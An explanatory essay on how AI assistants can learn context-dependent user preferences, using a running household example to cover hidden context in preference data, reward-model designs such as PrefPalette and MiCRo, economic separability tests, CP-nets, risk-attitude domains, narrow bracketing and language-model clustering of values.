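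The compromise also depends on how the data is processed. Some developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks options by how many others they beat. This is another voting rule, Copeland's, and it puts soup first. Near-duplicates can also change the result. If the assistant adds three more soups that Ruth can't tell apart from the first, each soup has a Borda count of 54% and stew falls to 52%, so soup overtakes stew even though her tastes haven't changed.

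The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about grants for poorer students, who need that information badly. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants. The same can happen with one person's choices over a week. Suppose a spicy curry is 1 point better than a mild one for Ruth on four evenings in five, but 10 points worse on the fifth, when she has to get up early. On average it is 1.2 points worse, yet she picks it 80% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

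If the hidden context adds the same kind of random disturbance to every option, independently, the learned order of the options will normally match the order of their averages. Slips may work like this, but the day of the week doesn't, because the same day that raises Ruth's liking for heavy meals lowers her liking for light ones.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each option a range of scores instead of one. They then calculate how much of the variation comes from differences between options:

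$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variation between options}}{\text{variation between options} + \text{average variation within an option}}$$

The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness, and 0.53 when the model was trained on both with nothing to mark which was which. In another version the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. No fixed threshold would work for both versions, so a designer should compare values within one version. A low r² doesn't identify the missing context, and it may not come from a nameable context, because the researchers' definition of hidden context includes ordinary noise.

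The range of scores is still useful. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each prompt with one safe reply and one harmful reply. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of the prompts. When the researchers judged each reply by the low end of its range instead, that share fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped by only two percentage points.

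### What it costs to use too many contexts

A designer who has seen these problems may want to record everything. Suppose the assistant distinguishes two types of day, three places and four kinds of company, which makes 24 contexts. If it has 600 comparisons of soup and curry, spread evenly, each context gets 25. For a preference near 50%, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} = 0.10$$

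An estimate from one context could therefore easily be wrong by 10 percentage points, whereas an estimate from all 600 comparisons has a standard error of about two points. Suppose Ruth actually prefers soup 60% of the time in every context. In each context, she has a 15% chance of picking soup in fewer than half of the 25 comparisons. She would then seem to prefer curry in three or four of the 24 contexts, and the assistant would wrongly serve it there. Estimates from a realistic log would be worse, because it contains only dozens of dinners and some contexts hardly ever occur.

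The problem is worse for text. *Fisher Random Walk* notes that there are far too many possible prompts to a language model to treat each one as its own category.

A compromise is to keep the contexts but pull each estimate towards the overall one. Suppose Ruth picks soup 10 times out of 25 (40%) in one context, and 60% of the time overall. If the assistant counts the overall rate as another 25 comparisons, its estimate for that context is (10 + 15) / 50, or 50%. With 250 comparisons in that context at the same 40%, the estimate would be 42%, because the overall rate has less influence when there is more data. Li, Nicholls and colleagues do something similar for rankings from several groups of data. They arrange the preferences in a tree, with shared preferences at the root and each group's own preferences at the leaves. One parameter controls how closely the groups follow the root.

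### Building context into a model

The simplest design is to label each comparison with its context and fit a separate model to the data from each context. This is reasonable for Ruth's lunches, which need only two models. But nothing learned in one context helps in another, and a new context needs new data. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that can ignore a cold stove but should stay away from a hot one. With separate models, the robot would have to learn about the hot stove from scratch, although its owner wanted safety in both cases.

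Another approach is to describe every option by the same features and let only the weights of those features depend on the context. Suppose soup scores 3 for thrift and 1 for flavour, and curry scores 1 and 3. If Ruth gives thrift a weight of 0.7 and flavour 0.3 on weeknights, soup gets 2.4 points and curry 1.6. On Fridays she swaps the weights, so curry gets 2.4 and soup 1.6. The assistant needs to learn only a few weights for each context, and it can apply them to a dish she has never tried.

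PrefPalette, a system by Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, uses this idea to predict which of two comments a Reddit community will vote for. Its designers chose 19 attributes, made up of nine features of style, such as politeness and humour, and Schwartz's ten values. Training has two stages:

- A large language model rewrites comments to show more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest the same. For each attribute, a small model learns from these pairs to recognise which comment has more of it.
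- The main model reads a post and a comment, gives each attribute a weight that depends on what it has read, and combines the weighted attributes with its own reading to predict the votes. Towards the end of training, the designers gradually remove the attribute models, so the finished system can run without them.

Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted the more popular comment 84.9% of the time. The paper's summary reports a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, but this is a relative gain over a general model that was prompted for the task and scored 57.9%. The best specialised competitor and the researchers' own model without attributes both scored 83.7%, so the attributes added only about one percentage point. The main benefit of the attributes may be that people can read their weights. For example, long answers count for more in a history forum than in one for animated images. These weights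 are only rough guides, since the correlation between length and votes in the history forum was 0.12.

Weights can't express every effect of context. A price of £12 may be extravagant for a Tuesday dinner and modest for a birthday. Ruth's dislike of extravagance is the same on both days, but what counts as extravagant has changed. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues handle such cases with calibrated features, which adjust the value of a feature before the model weighs it against others. If s is the full state of the robot's surroundings and φ is a base feature such as distance from the stove, the calibrated feature is:

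$$\phi'(s) = g(\phi(s), s)$$

g should give every distance from the stove the same value when the stove is off, and give a low value to positions close by when it is hot. To teach g, the robot shows someone two situations and asks in which one it better respects the distance from the stove, with "equally" as a possible answer. It then asks which situation the person prefers overall, and uses the answers to learn how much each calibrated feature matters. The preference for safety stays fixed and can carry over to other tasks.

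The researchers first tested this with simulated people and a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. With five to ten questions about overall preference, their method was up to 15% more accurate than the alternatives, which had learned from the same number of earlier questions. Some alternatives were at a disadvantage because they split 100 earlier questions among 25 or 50 training tasks, leaving four or two per task. The method's advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

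In a user study, 12 participants each taught two features by answering 100 questions per feature. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature, one untrained and three trained on 25, 50 or all 100 of their answers. They rated every trained version above the untrained one, and the 50-answer version significantly above the 25-answer version. Ratings did not differ significantly between 50 and 100 answers, so the researchers report only partial support for their prediction that more answers would help. Six participants shared a general pattern for how far a utensil should stay from a person, and the other six had five different variations on it, so a default setting would have suited some participants but not others.

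Both of these designs start from features that someone has named. MiCRo, by Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead looks for different patterns of preference in unlabelled comparisons. It has several scoring models, called heads, and a router that decides how much each head counts for a given prompt x. If head k has weight w_k and score r_k, then:

$$P(a \text{ over } b \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x) \, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b))}}$$

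In the first stage, the heads and the router train together on ordinary comparisons. When answers conflict, different heads can specialise in different answers. In the second stage, the heads stay fixed and the router learns from 50 examples per attribute, each with a description of the context, such as a request for a scientifically rigorous reply. After each example, a head's weight rises if it predicted the choice well and falls if it didn't. Suppose two heads start with equal weight and give the actual choice probabilities of 90% and 20%. At a standard setting, the router then trains towards new target weights of 0.9 / 1.1 and 0.2 / 1.1, or 82% and 18%.

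Shen and colleagues also prove that when comparisons come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that extra capacity cannot remove. Their lower bound includes the term 2ρK × V, where K is the number of groups, ρ is a minimum share for each group, and V is the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. If we treat Ruth's workdays and rest days as groups, K is 2, ρ is 0.3 and V is 0.16, which gives 0.19. The pooled lunch model's extra error, measured by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to her choices, is 0.32. The proof assumes that every group is present for every prompt. That assumption would fail if the prompt included the day, and one model could then learn both patterns.

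On two collections of chatbot replies rated on several dimensions, MiCRo was right 78.3% and 82.2% of the time, against 76.3% and 65.9% for a single model. The second gap is larger partly because the researchers mixed comparisons made on different dimensions and left out of the training data any pair on which all dimensions agreed. This setup is especially hard for a model that gives each reply a single score.

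The four designs need different information in advance:

| Design | What someone has to supply | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | A context label for every choice | Scores within each context |
| PrefPalette | The attributes, and the post around each comment | How much each attribute counts there |
| Calibrated features | The base features, and a state that includes the relevant facts | Which facts alter a feature, and how |
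| MiCRo | The number of heads, and some examples with their context | Patterns of preference, and when each applies |

MiCRo comes closest to discovering a context without help, since one of its heads could learn Ruth's preference for elaborate dinners before anyone mentioned her sister. But the head would be unlabelled, and the router couldn't select it at the right times unless its input indicated a visit. Calibrated features can be used to learn that stove heat matters and the laptop's position doesn't, but only if the robot measures stove heat.

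### Contexts missing from the training data

A tester has to hold back whole contexts to find out how a model handles new ones. If the assistant's developer sets aside a random fifth of Ruth's dinners, Fridays will appear in both the training and test data, and a model that has only memorised what she does on Fridays will pass.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ran this kind of test on new types of people. Their model predicts a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without further training. In a simulation, a simple version was 93.6% accurate for the types of people it had trained on and 78.3% accurate for a new type. For a version built on GPT-2, the figures were 92.5% and 69.4%.

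Adding response times reduced the drop. In a common model of decision-making, people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. If Ruth nearly always picks stew over both fish and salad, it is hard to tell from her choices which of the two she likes less, but a quicker answer suggests a stronger preference for stew over that option. With response times, the simple version scored 89.1% on the new type and the GPT-2 version 87.5%.

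The researchers also used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices, the model scored 67.5% on familiar types and 63.1% on new ones without response times, and 71.0% and 70.5% with them. This is encouraging, but response times would be hard for a household assistant to interpret, since Ruth may answer slowly just because she is stirring a pan.

Sun and colleagues also prove that their simplified model can't always learn a new person's preferences from choices alone, however many it is given. This is a limit of the model rather than the data, since ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with known features could recover the person's weights from enough varied choices. That fitting would have to be rerun for each person, though.

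Other designs also lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar data. PrefPalette, trained on comments from 2022, fell from 84.9% accuracy to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. MiCRo had led by 16 points on one collection. When Shen and colleagues trained it on other collections and tested it on that one, it scored about 81%, while single models trained on the same collections scored 78% and 80%. Those single models did far better than the one trained on the test collection, which suggests that most of the 16-point lead came from the conflicting training data.

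In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) report much larger gains in a simulation of drivers choosing routes. Their model learns how road features affect the distribution of drivers' preferences, and can then predict choices on road networks it hasn't seen. When they used it to assign drivers to passengers, the squared error in expected costs was between 1.6 and 25 times smaller than with competing methods that also allowed for risk. However, the new networks came from the same random process as the old ones. This makes the test easier than Sun and colleagues', where the new type of person came from a different distribution.

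A week in a holiday cottage would be a hard test for Ruth's assistant. If it used a separate model for each context, it couldn't make a prediction, because none of the context labels covers the cottage. A model that describes evenings by features could suggest curry, because she has no work the next day, as on a Friday. But her log doesn't show whether she has curry on Fridays because she is free the next day or because the working week is over, and those two explanations give different predictions for the Wednesday of her holiday. The assistant could ask her on the first evening.

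## Testing whether a group of choices forms a domain

Economists call a group of choices separable if a person's ranking of the options inside it doesn't depend on anything outside it. A separable group can be treated as its own domain, so meals form a domain for Ruth if she ranks them in the same order no matter who she eats with, what her budget is or what she has planned for the evening.

Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives a definition that we can apply to meals. If m and m′ are two meals and z is everything else about the day, then:

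$$(m, z) \succcurlyeq (m', z) \text{ for some } z \;\Longrightarrow\; (m, z') \succcurlyeq (m', z') \text{ for every } z'$$

Both sides of each comparison share the same background, so soup on holiday is never compared with curry after work. The definition requires only that if soup beats curry on one kind of day, it beats curry on every kind of day.

Bergstrom illustrates a failure with a commuter who would rather drive to work than cycle. She prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle when she has none. Cars and bicycles therefore don't form a domain of their own, because her ranking of them depends on how much petrol she has.

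### What separability lets a system do

If food, money and evenings are each separable from the rest, Ruth's utility function has what economists call the weakly separable form:

$$U = F(u_1(\text{food}),\, u_2(\text{money}),\, u_3(\text{evenings}))$$

Each u scores one domain by itself, and F can be any function of those scores that increases when one of them increases. Bergstrom proves that a group of choices is separable if and only if it can be given its own score in this way. An assistant that learned u₁ from quiet Tuesdays could then use it to choose meals on any other day. It could also split a decision into two stages. In Bergstrom's example, a shopper first works out the best way to spend any given clothes budget, then decides how large that budget should be.

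The additively separable form is stronger, because F only adds:

$$U = u_1(\text{food}) + u_2(\text{money}) + u_3(\text{evenings})$$

Suppose Ruth would pay £4 to have fish instead of an omelette on a free evening. Under the weakly separable form, that price might fall to £1 before a concert, though she would still prefer fish. Under the additive form, the price must stay the same if she has the same amount of money. Both forms let the assistant choose the best meal, but only the additive form lets it reuse trade-offs between domains in other situations.

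The additive form also needs far less data. Five meals, four levels of spending and three kinds of evening make 60 combinations. An additive model describes them with 12 numbers, one for each meal, spending level and kind of evening. The weak form gives the order within each domain, but F may still need a separate value for each of the 60 combinations.

With three or more domains that matter to the person, and under some technical conditions, preferences are additive if and only if every combination of domains is also separable. For example, food and money together must be separable from evenings. Two domains need a different test, which Bergstrom illustrates with the utility function x + y + xy², where x and y are amounts of two goods. More of either good is always better, so each is separable. But (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If the preferences were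 additive, adding these two ties and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides would make (1, 2) tie with (8, 0). But they score 7 and 8, so no additive function represents these preferences.

### Forty questions about breakfast

Ruth's dinner choices vary too much with the day to pass the test, so the assistant might start with breakfast. Five breakfasts make ten pairs, so asking about each pair against four backgrounds takes 40 questions. The table shows some invented answers, along with what she says about drinks at dinner.

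| Background | Breakfasts, best to worst | Drink with dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, usual budget, free evening | Porridge, eggs, toast, yoghurt, pancakes | Juice over wine |
| Her sister is staying | Porridge, eggs, toast, yoghurt, pancakes | Wine over juice |
| Money is tight | Porridge, eggs, toast, yoghurt, pancakes | Juice over wine |
| She has a concert that evening | Porridge, eggs, toast, yoghurt, pancakes | Juice over wine |

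The breakfast choices pass the test, at least for these backgrounds, but the drink choices fail because Ruth has wine with guests and juice when she is alone. The assistant can rank drinks separately for each kind of company, or it can widen the domain to include company and test whether the larger group is separable from everything else.

Separability can run in only one direction. If Ruth would rather have her sister there whatever they drink, her ranking of company doesn't depend on the drink, although her ranking of drinks depends on the company. Beveridge and Calaway (2018), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, give the example of a shopper with this ranking:

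$$\text{burgers and buns} \succ \text{only burgers} \succ \text{neither} \succ \text{only buns}$$

A shopper might want burgers whether or not she gets buns, but want buns only if she gets burgers. On a form with a separate question for each item, she would have to guess whether she will get burgers when she answers the question about buns. Voters have the same problem when a ballot contains several related proposals. Beveridge and Calaway cite a result by Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou that separate votes can produce the combination every voter likes least.

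Real answers also contain slips. If one answer in twenty is a slip, 40 answers will contain about two, and Ruth has a 13% chance of making none. The assistant should therefore look at where the reversals fall. Three or more slips among the ten questions for one background would happen only about 1% of the time, so a cluster like that suggests that her preferences really do depend on the background. A single reversal, such as the one about wine, is worth asking about again.

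A test with four backgrounds that each change one thing can also miss the effects of combined changes. Ruth might keep her usual order when her sister stays and when money is tight, but not when both happen together. Testing every combination of company, budget and evening plans would take eight backgrounds and 80 questions. If the assistant assumes that her answers are transitive, it can sort five breakfasts with at most seven questions per background, but it can't detect a loop.

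A system can also look for evidence in a log of past choices. *Separable joint choices* (2025) considers people who pick from several lists at once, such as snacks, drinks and dairy products. A list fails the paper's test if the person picks differently from it on two occasions when its contents are the same but the other lists have changed. In the paper's example, a customer has tea with scones and coffee with cantucci, so drinks fail the test and dairy products pass.

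The paper shows that five tests are enough to check ten lists if the log is complete, meaning that it covers every combination of possible lists. The analyst can arrange the ten lists into five groups of four, so that any two groups share exactly one list, and test each group. If all five groups are separable, so is each list, because the overlap of two separable groups is also separable. Every other combination of the lists is then separable too.

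This method doesn't measure trade-offs. Someone who picks a dinner from one list and a film from another can have her favourite of each, so she never shows how much of one she would give up for the other. Her choices can also pass without being consistent. *Separable joint choices* proves that choices can be separable without maximising any ranking. Ruth's cycle of preferences among stew, omelette and fish would pass if it ran in the same direction in every background.

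Budgets force trade-offs, but they make the analysis harder. Quah (2013), in *A revealed preference test for weakly separable preferences*, shows that a weakly separable utility function can explain a finite record of prices and purchases if and only if some separable ranking of a finite set of bundles fits the record. A computer could in principle check every ranking, but ten bundles can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, even without ties.

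Ruth never faced the same choice on both occasions, so the assistant has to ask her directly about the walk and the taxi. It could ask whether she would pay £12 to save twenty minutes on a grocery trip, and whether she would walk for twenty minutes to save £3 on the way to a concert. If her answers depend on the occasion, money and time aren't separable from it. The assistant could then repeat the grocery question for a shop that is about to close, to check whether a deadline explains the difference.

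### Gorman's theorem on overlapping domains

Designers may want some choices to belong to two domains. Exercise could go with food under "health" and with evenings out under "leisure". The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that domains can overlap like this only if a person's preferences have a very simple structure.

Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, explains the theorem and extends it to gambles. Two groups overlap if they share something and neither contains the other. If both are separable, then so are their union, the part they share, what is left of each group without that part, and the two leftovers taken together. If health (food and exercise) and leisure (exercise and evenings) are both domains for Ruth, the following must be domains too:

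- exercise
- food
- evenings
- food and evenings together
- food, exercise and evenings together

With the original two groups, this list covers every combination of the three parts. By the rule for three or more domains, the scores for food, exercise and evenings must therefore add up:

$$U = F(u_1(\text{food}) + u_2(\text{exercise}) + u_3(\text{evenings}),\, \text{everything else})$$

A designer who lists exercise under both health and leisure, and treats both as domains, assumes a lot about the user. For example, the amount of dinner Ruth would give up for a longer evening out can't depend on how much exercise she has had. But Ruth wants a bigger dinner after a run, so food isn't separable from exercise, and health and leisure can't both be domains for her. The assistant could merge them or stop treating at least one of them as independent of the rest. Keeney also shows that the requirement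 extends along chains of overlapping domains, so if a third domain overlaps leisure, the third domain's parts have to be separable as well.

The theorem has conditions that household choices often don't meet. Amounts must vary continuously, which is true of minutes of exercise but not of a choice between soup and curry. Every combination must be possible, which isn't true if the concert hall serves only sandwiches. The groups must also be strictly separable, meaning that a better option within a group always makes the person better off overall. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails without this condition. The condition would fail for Ruth if a heavy cold sometimes left her indifferent between all meals.

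With yes-or-no options, only the result about the shared part is sure to hold. Beveridge and Calaway also prove that any collection of domains could describe someone's preferences if every two domains are either nested or share no choices. A partition of Ruth's choices, or a tree of domains within domains, is therefore always logically possible, but the assistant still has to check whether it fits her preferences.

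We can't assume that most groups will pass. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, which a person can rank without ties in 24 ways. In eight of these rankings, the preferred answer to each question depends on the answer to the other. Hodge and TerHaar (2008) prove in *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences* that as the number of questions grows, the chance that a random ranking has no separable groups approaches 1. People's preferences aren't random rankings, so this doesn't estimate how often real groups fail, but it means that separability needs some cause in the person's tastes or way of deciding.

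A purchase can belong to two groups because it serves two purposes, as electricity does when it powers both the oven and the television. In *Latent Separability*, Blundell and Robin (2000) allow for this by applying separability to the purposes instead of the purchases. The groups can then share goods without Gorman's consequences applying to the goods themselves. To identify the groups, a researcher needs some goods that belong to only one of them. For example, Ruth might take taxis for both comfort and punctuality. To separate the two purposes, the assistant would need something she buys only for comfort.

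### Representing groups that fail

When a group of choices fails the test, a conditional preference network, or CP-net, can record what the group depends on. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) sets out the method. A CP-net is a diagram with a node for each feature of the options and an arrow from one feature to another if the ranking of the second feature's values depends on the first. Each node has a table ranking its feature's values, with one row for every relevant combination of values of the features that point to it.

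Suppose Ruth's evenings vary in company, drink and music:

| Feature | Depends on | Ranking, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Nothing | Guests over alone |
| Drink | Company | With guests, wine over juice; alone, juice over wine |
| Music | Nothing | Bach over jazz |

The assistant finds the best evening by following the arrows. It first picks guests, then wine because it is the best drink with guests, and then Bach. If her sister can't come, it fixes company at "alone" and picks juice.

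The assistant can also compare two evenings by looking for a series of single changes that leads from one to the other and improves the evening each time. If Ruth is alone with wine, switching to juice is an improvement. Adding guests improves the evening again, and so does switching back to wine once they have arrived. For a given choice of music, her order is therefore:

$$\text{guests, wine} \succ \text{guests, juice} \succ \text{alone, juice} \succ \text{alone, wine}$$

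Suppose a person prefers having guests to being alone, and which drink they prefer depends on whether they have guests. A CP-net with an arrow from company to drink will rank an evening with guests and the wrong drink above an evening alone with the right one. CP-nets generally give a feature at the start of an arrow priority over the feature it points to, so a designer should check that the person has the same priorities.

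The table's four rankings settle 22 of the 28 pairs of evenings. The other six involve trade-offs. For example, the network doesn't determine whether Ruth prefers an evening with guests, wine and jazz to one with guests, juice and Bach. The assistant would have to ask her how much the drink and the music matter, or learn scores for them.

CP-nets work best with few arrows. If the drink depended on four features with two values each, its table would need 16 rows. In larger networks, a computer may also need a very long search to decide whether one option beats another. If the preferred drink depends on the snack and the preferred snack depends on the drink, the arrows form a circle and there is no feature to start from. Treating each pairing of a drink and a snack as one option avoids this, but there are then more options to compare.

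### Is risk-taking one domain or several?

A system can rank the options in a separable group without information about other choices. Designers also hope to use domains to predict where else a learned preference will apply, for example whether someone who is cautious with savings will be cautious on a mountain. These are different properties. Ruth could be bold in sport and timid with money, with her ranking in each domain unaffected by what happens in the other. Or she could be equally cautious in both, but stop climbing whenever her savings fall.

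Psychologists have studied how attitudes carry over from one area of life to another, most closely for attitudes to risk. *A domain-specific risk-attitude scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) introduced the DOSPERT questionnaire, in which people rate how likely they are to do risky things in five areas: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. The 30-item revision that Blais and Weber published in 2006 includes betting a day's income on the horses, driving without a seat belt and bungee jumping.

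The original study found that people weren't consistently cautious or bold across these areas. Women reported being less willing than men to take risks in every area except the social one. These findings suggest that a system shouldn't use a single number to represent how much risk a person will accept.

The questionnaire also asks how risky each activity seems and how much benefit the person expects. Weber and colleagues used the answers to break down willingness to take a risk:

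$$\text{willingness} = a \times \text{expected benefit} + b \times \text{perceived risk} + c$$

The coefficient b measures the person's attitude to perceived risk, and is negative if risk puts her off. Differences between domains, and between men and women, mostly reflected the benefits and risks people perceived, not b. A climber may therefore dislike danger as much as other people do, but go up a cliff because she thinks it is safer or more enjoyable than they do. A system that stored only her choices would treat this difference in belief as a difference in attitude, as it would with the diner who switched to steak after hearing about the snails.

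In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults a much wider range of measures. The 39 measures included questionnaires, games with real money, and questions about how often people did risky things such as smoking. The researchers' statistical model contained a general factor of risk preference, which they called R, and several more specific factors. R was stable in a smaller group who repeated the tests six months later.

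These findings can both be right. In fact, the DOSPERT scales were among the measures from which Frey and colleagues extracted R. A person's score in domain d can have a part that all domains share and a part of its own:

$$\text{score}_d = R + S_d + \text{noise}$$

Suppose R accounts for 30% of the variation in each of five domains, and the rest is specific to that domain or noise. Any two domains then have a correlation of only 0.3, so many people will be bold in one and cautious in the other. But averaging each person's five scores partly cancels out the domain-specific parts and the noise, so R accounts for 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5), or about 68%, of the variation in the average. Researchers are therefore more likely to notice what the domains share when they combine many measures than when they compare individual domains.

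With the same invented figures, if Ruth is one standard deviation bolder than average in recreation, the best guess is that she is 0.3 standard deviations bolder than average with money. If she is one standard deviation bolder in all four other domains, the guess rises to 0.63. The four domains together still explain only about 19% of the variance between people in the fifth. The assistant should therefore start a new domain with a weak guess based on the others and let evidence from the domain itself soon outweigh it.

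Frey and colleagues found that R, the general factor, came mainly from what people said about themselves, and that the games correlated only weakly with those reports. For a system that learns from behaviour, a few bets in an app would therefore be a poor guide to whether Ruth will invest her savings or go climbing, and asking her might work better.

### When people decide within a domain but the choices interact

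A person may treat two choices as separate even when their results combine. Economists call this narrow bracketing. *Separable joint choices* reports an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) in which people made two decisions at the same sitting. In one, they chose between:

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and otherwise nothing

In the other, they chose between:

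- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise nothing

Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. The combination of A and D was the most popular, with 73%, and only 3% chose B and C. But the two decisions affect the same total:

| Combination | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

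B and C together are $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters offered the two combinations as a single choice, everyone picked B and C.

Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2009) showed in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that some set of choices will lead a narrow bracketer to a combination that is worse in this way, unless her attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has.

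This is a problem for the separability test, because someone who considers each decision alone will choose A over B whatever the other decision offers, and so will pass. A system using the test would then put the two decisions in separate domains, even though both affect the same bank balance. Passing shows that she makes the decisions separately, but her aims may still connect them.

Mental accounting, a term from the economist Richard Thaler, is a related habit of assigning money to categories and treating each as a separate budget. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 questions, people imagined arriving at a theatre to see a play that cost $10. If they had lost a $10 note on the way, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. If they had already bought a ticket and lost it, only 46% said they would buy another. In both cases they are $10 poorer and have no ticket, but many people seem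 to count the lost ticket towards the cost of the play and the lost note towards something else.

That question was hypothetical, but in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013), Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found similar behaviour in real purchases. When the prices of all grades of petrol rose together, drivers switched to cheaper grades far more than the loss of income could explain. They seemed to have a budget for petrol and to economise within it, even though they could have saved the same money elsewhere.

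### Whose boundary should the system use?

A system that learns from someone who brackets narrowly can copy the boundaries she uses or draw the ones her wider aims would support. Suppose Ruth allows herself £60 a month for takeaways and £200 for groceries. By the last Friday she has spent all £60 but has £40 left for groceries. If the assistant copies her boundary, it won't offer her a £14 curry. If it works from her aim of not worrying about money, it could offer the curry because she would still be within her combined budget of £260.

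It makes sense to copy the boundary because it predicts what Ruth will do and she can easily check whether the assistant has followed it. The limit may also be her way of stopping takeaways from becoming a habit. If so, it serves a preference about her own preferences, and an assistant that moved money between budgets whenever the total allowed it would defeat that purpose.

But copying can also preserve a plain mistake. Nobody who took A and D wanted to be $10 worse off, so they would have had little reason to welcome a system that learned to choose the same way for them.

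One way to tell these cases apart is to show the person the combined result. In the experiment, everyone chose the better combination once they saw it, which suggests that the original boundary was an oversight. If Ruth sees that she has £40 left for groceries and still doesn't want to spend it on curry, the assistant has reason to treat the limit as something she wants. This evidence is imperfect because the way the assistant groups and presents the options can affect her answer.

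The assistant can't ask about every pair of choices that might interact, so it should start with the pairs that cost the user the most money when treated separately. For £14 once a month, one question is probably enough. If Ruth kept £2,000 in savings at 2% interest while paying 20% on a £2,000 credit card debt, keeping the two separate would cost her about £360 a year. The assistant should then show her both accounts together and ask whether she is keeping the savings for emergencies or has never compared the two rates.

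## Grouping preferences with language models

A separability test can check whether preferences in a proposed domain can be treated separately from other preferences, but someone has to propose the domain first. For one household, food and money are obvious candidates. The designers of a chatbot with thousands of users have no obvious candidates, so some researchers have a language model read people's choices and build categories from them.

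*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) sorted the reasons people seemed to have for preferring one chatbot answer to another. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic sorted the values that the company's chatbot, Claude, showed in conversations with its users. That paper is relevant here for its method, because it sorted an AI system's values rather than people's preferences. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the method to sort the values at stake in dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit.

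### From choices to categories

Researchers first filter the data. Vodrahalli and colleagues took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They kept the 18,319 that were in English, had only one question and had a clear winner. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to remove the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. Chen and colleagues used 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums and left out a fifth because its topics were too general.

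The filter determines which preferences can appear. For example, removing ties excludes cases where the person liked both answers equally or couldn't compare them.

Next, a labeller names the reason behind each choice. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the question, both answers and the user's vote, and asked why the user had voted that way. If the user preferred an answer with one line of code, the model might write "conciseness" and add the code as a detail. They asked for "stylistic" reasons, which may partly explain why most of the final categories describe how an answer is written. They also asked the model to name each preference as something the user wanted more of, because a label such as "length" could otherwise mean that the user preferred either long or short answers.

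Researchers also have to decide how many reasons to assign to each choice. Most of the Chatbot Arena comparisons got two reasons, and Claude's conversations got four values on average. Chen and colleagues allowed only one value for each side of a dilemma, which they list as a limitation. Under their rule, Ruth's stew could count as saving money or saving time, but not both.

It can also be unclear whose preference the labeller has found. When Claude writes a prayer for someone, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it's doubtful whether Claude holds that value. Huang and colleagues found such cases hard to judge. The household assistant would have the same difficulty if Ruth ordered her sister's favourite wine. Huang and colleagues also used Claude as the labeller, and acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be quick to label text as showing helpfulness.

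A more basic problem is that a choice may not reveal its reason. If Ruth picks soup over curry, a labeller may write "thrift" when she only wanted something light. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore how they would respond to specific situations and which values they put first. People with different priorities sometimes gave similar answers. General questionnaires about values were also weak predictors of people's priorities in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people directly about their priorities.

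After labelling, the designer merges names that mean the same thing. Removing differences in spelling is harmless, but merging synonyms can lose information. For example, merging "cheap" with "good value" would hide the fact that someone who wants good value may pay more for a pan that lasts.

The next stage is clustering, which groups similar names. Vodrahalli and colleagues also used GPT-4o for this. They gave it random batches of fewer than 250 names, asked it to put similar ones under an umbrella term, and repeated the process until it had covered all of them. The prompt included examples, such as filing "brevity" under "concise" and "adherence to user request" under "follows instructions". "Concise", "follows instructions" and a third example, "clarity", are all among the final categories. It is hard to know whether they would have appeared without the examples, though they might have.

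The other two studies used k-means, a standard clustering method. Software first turns each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for k groups that make the following sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

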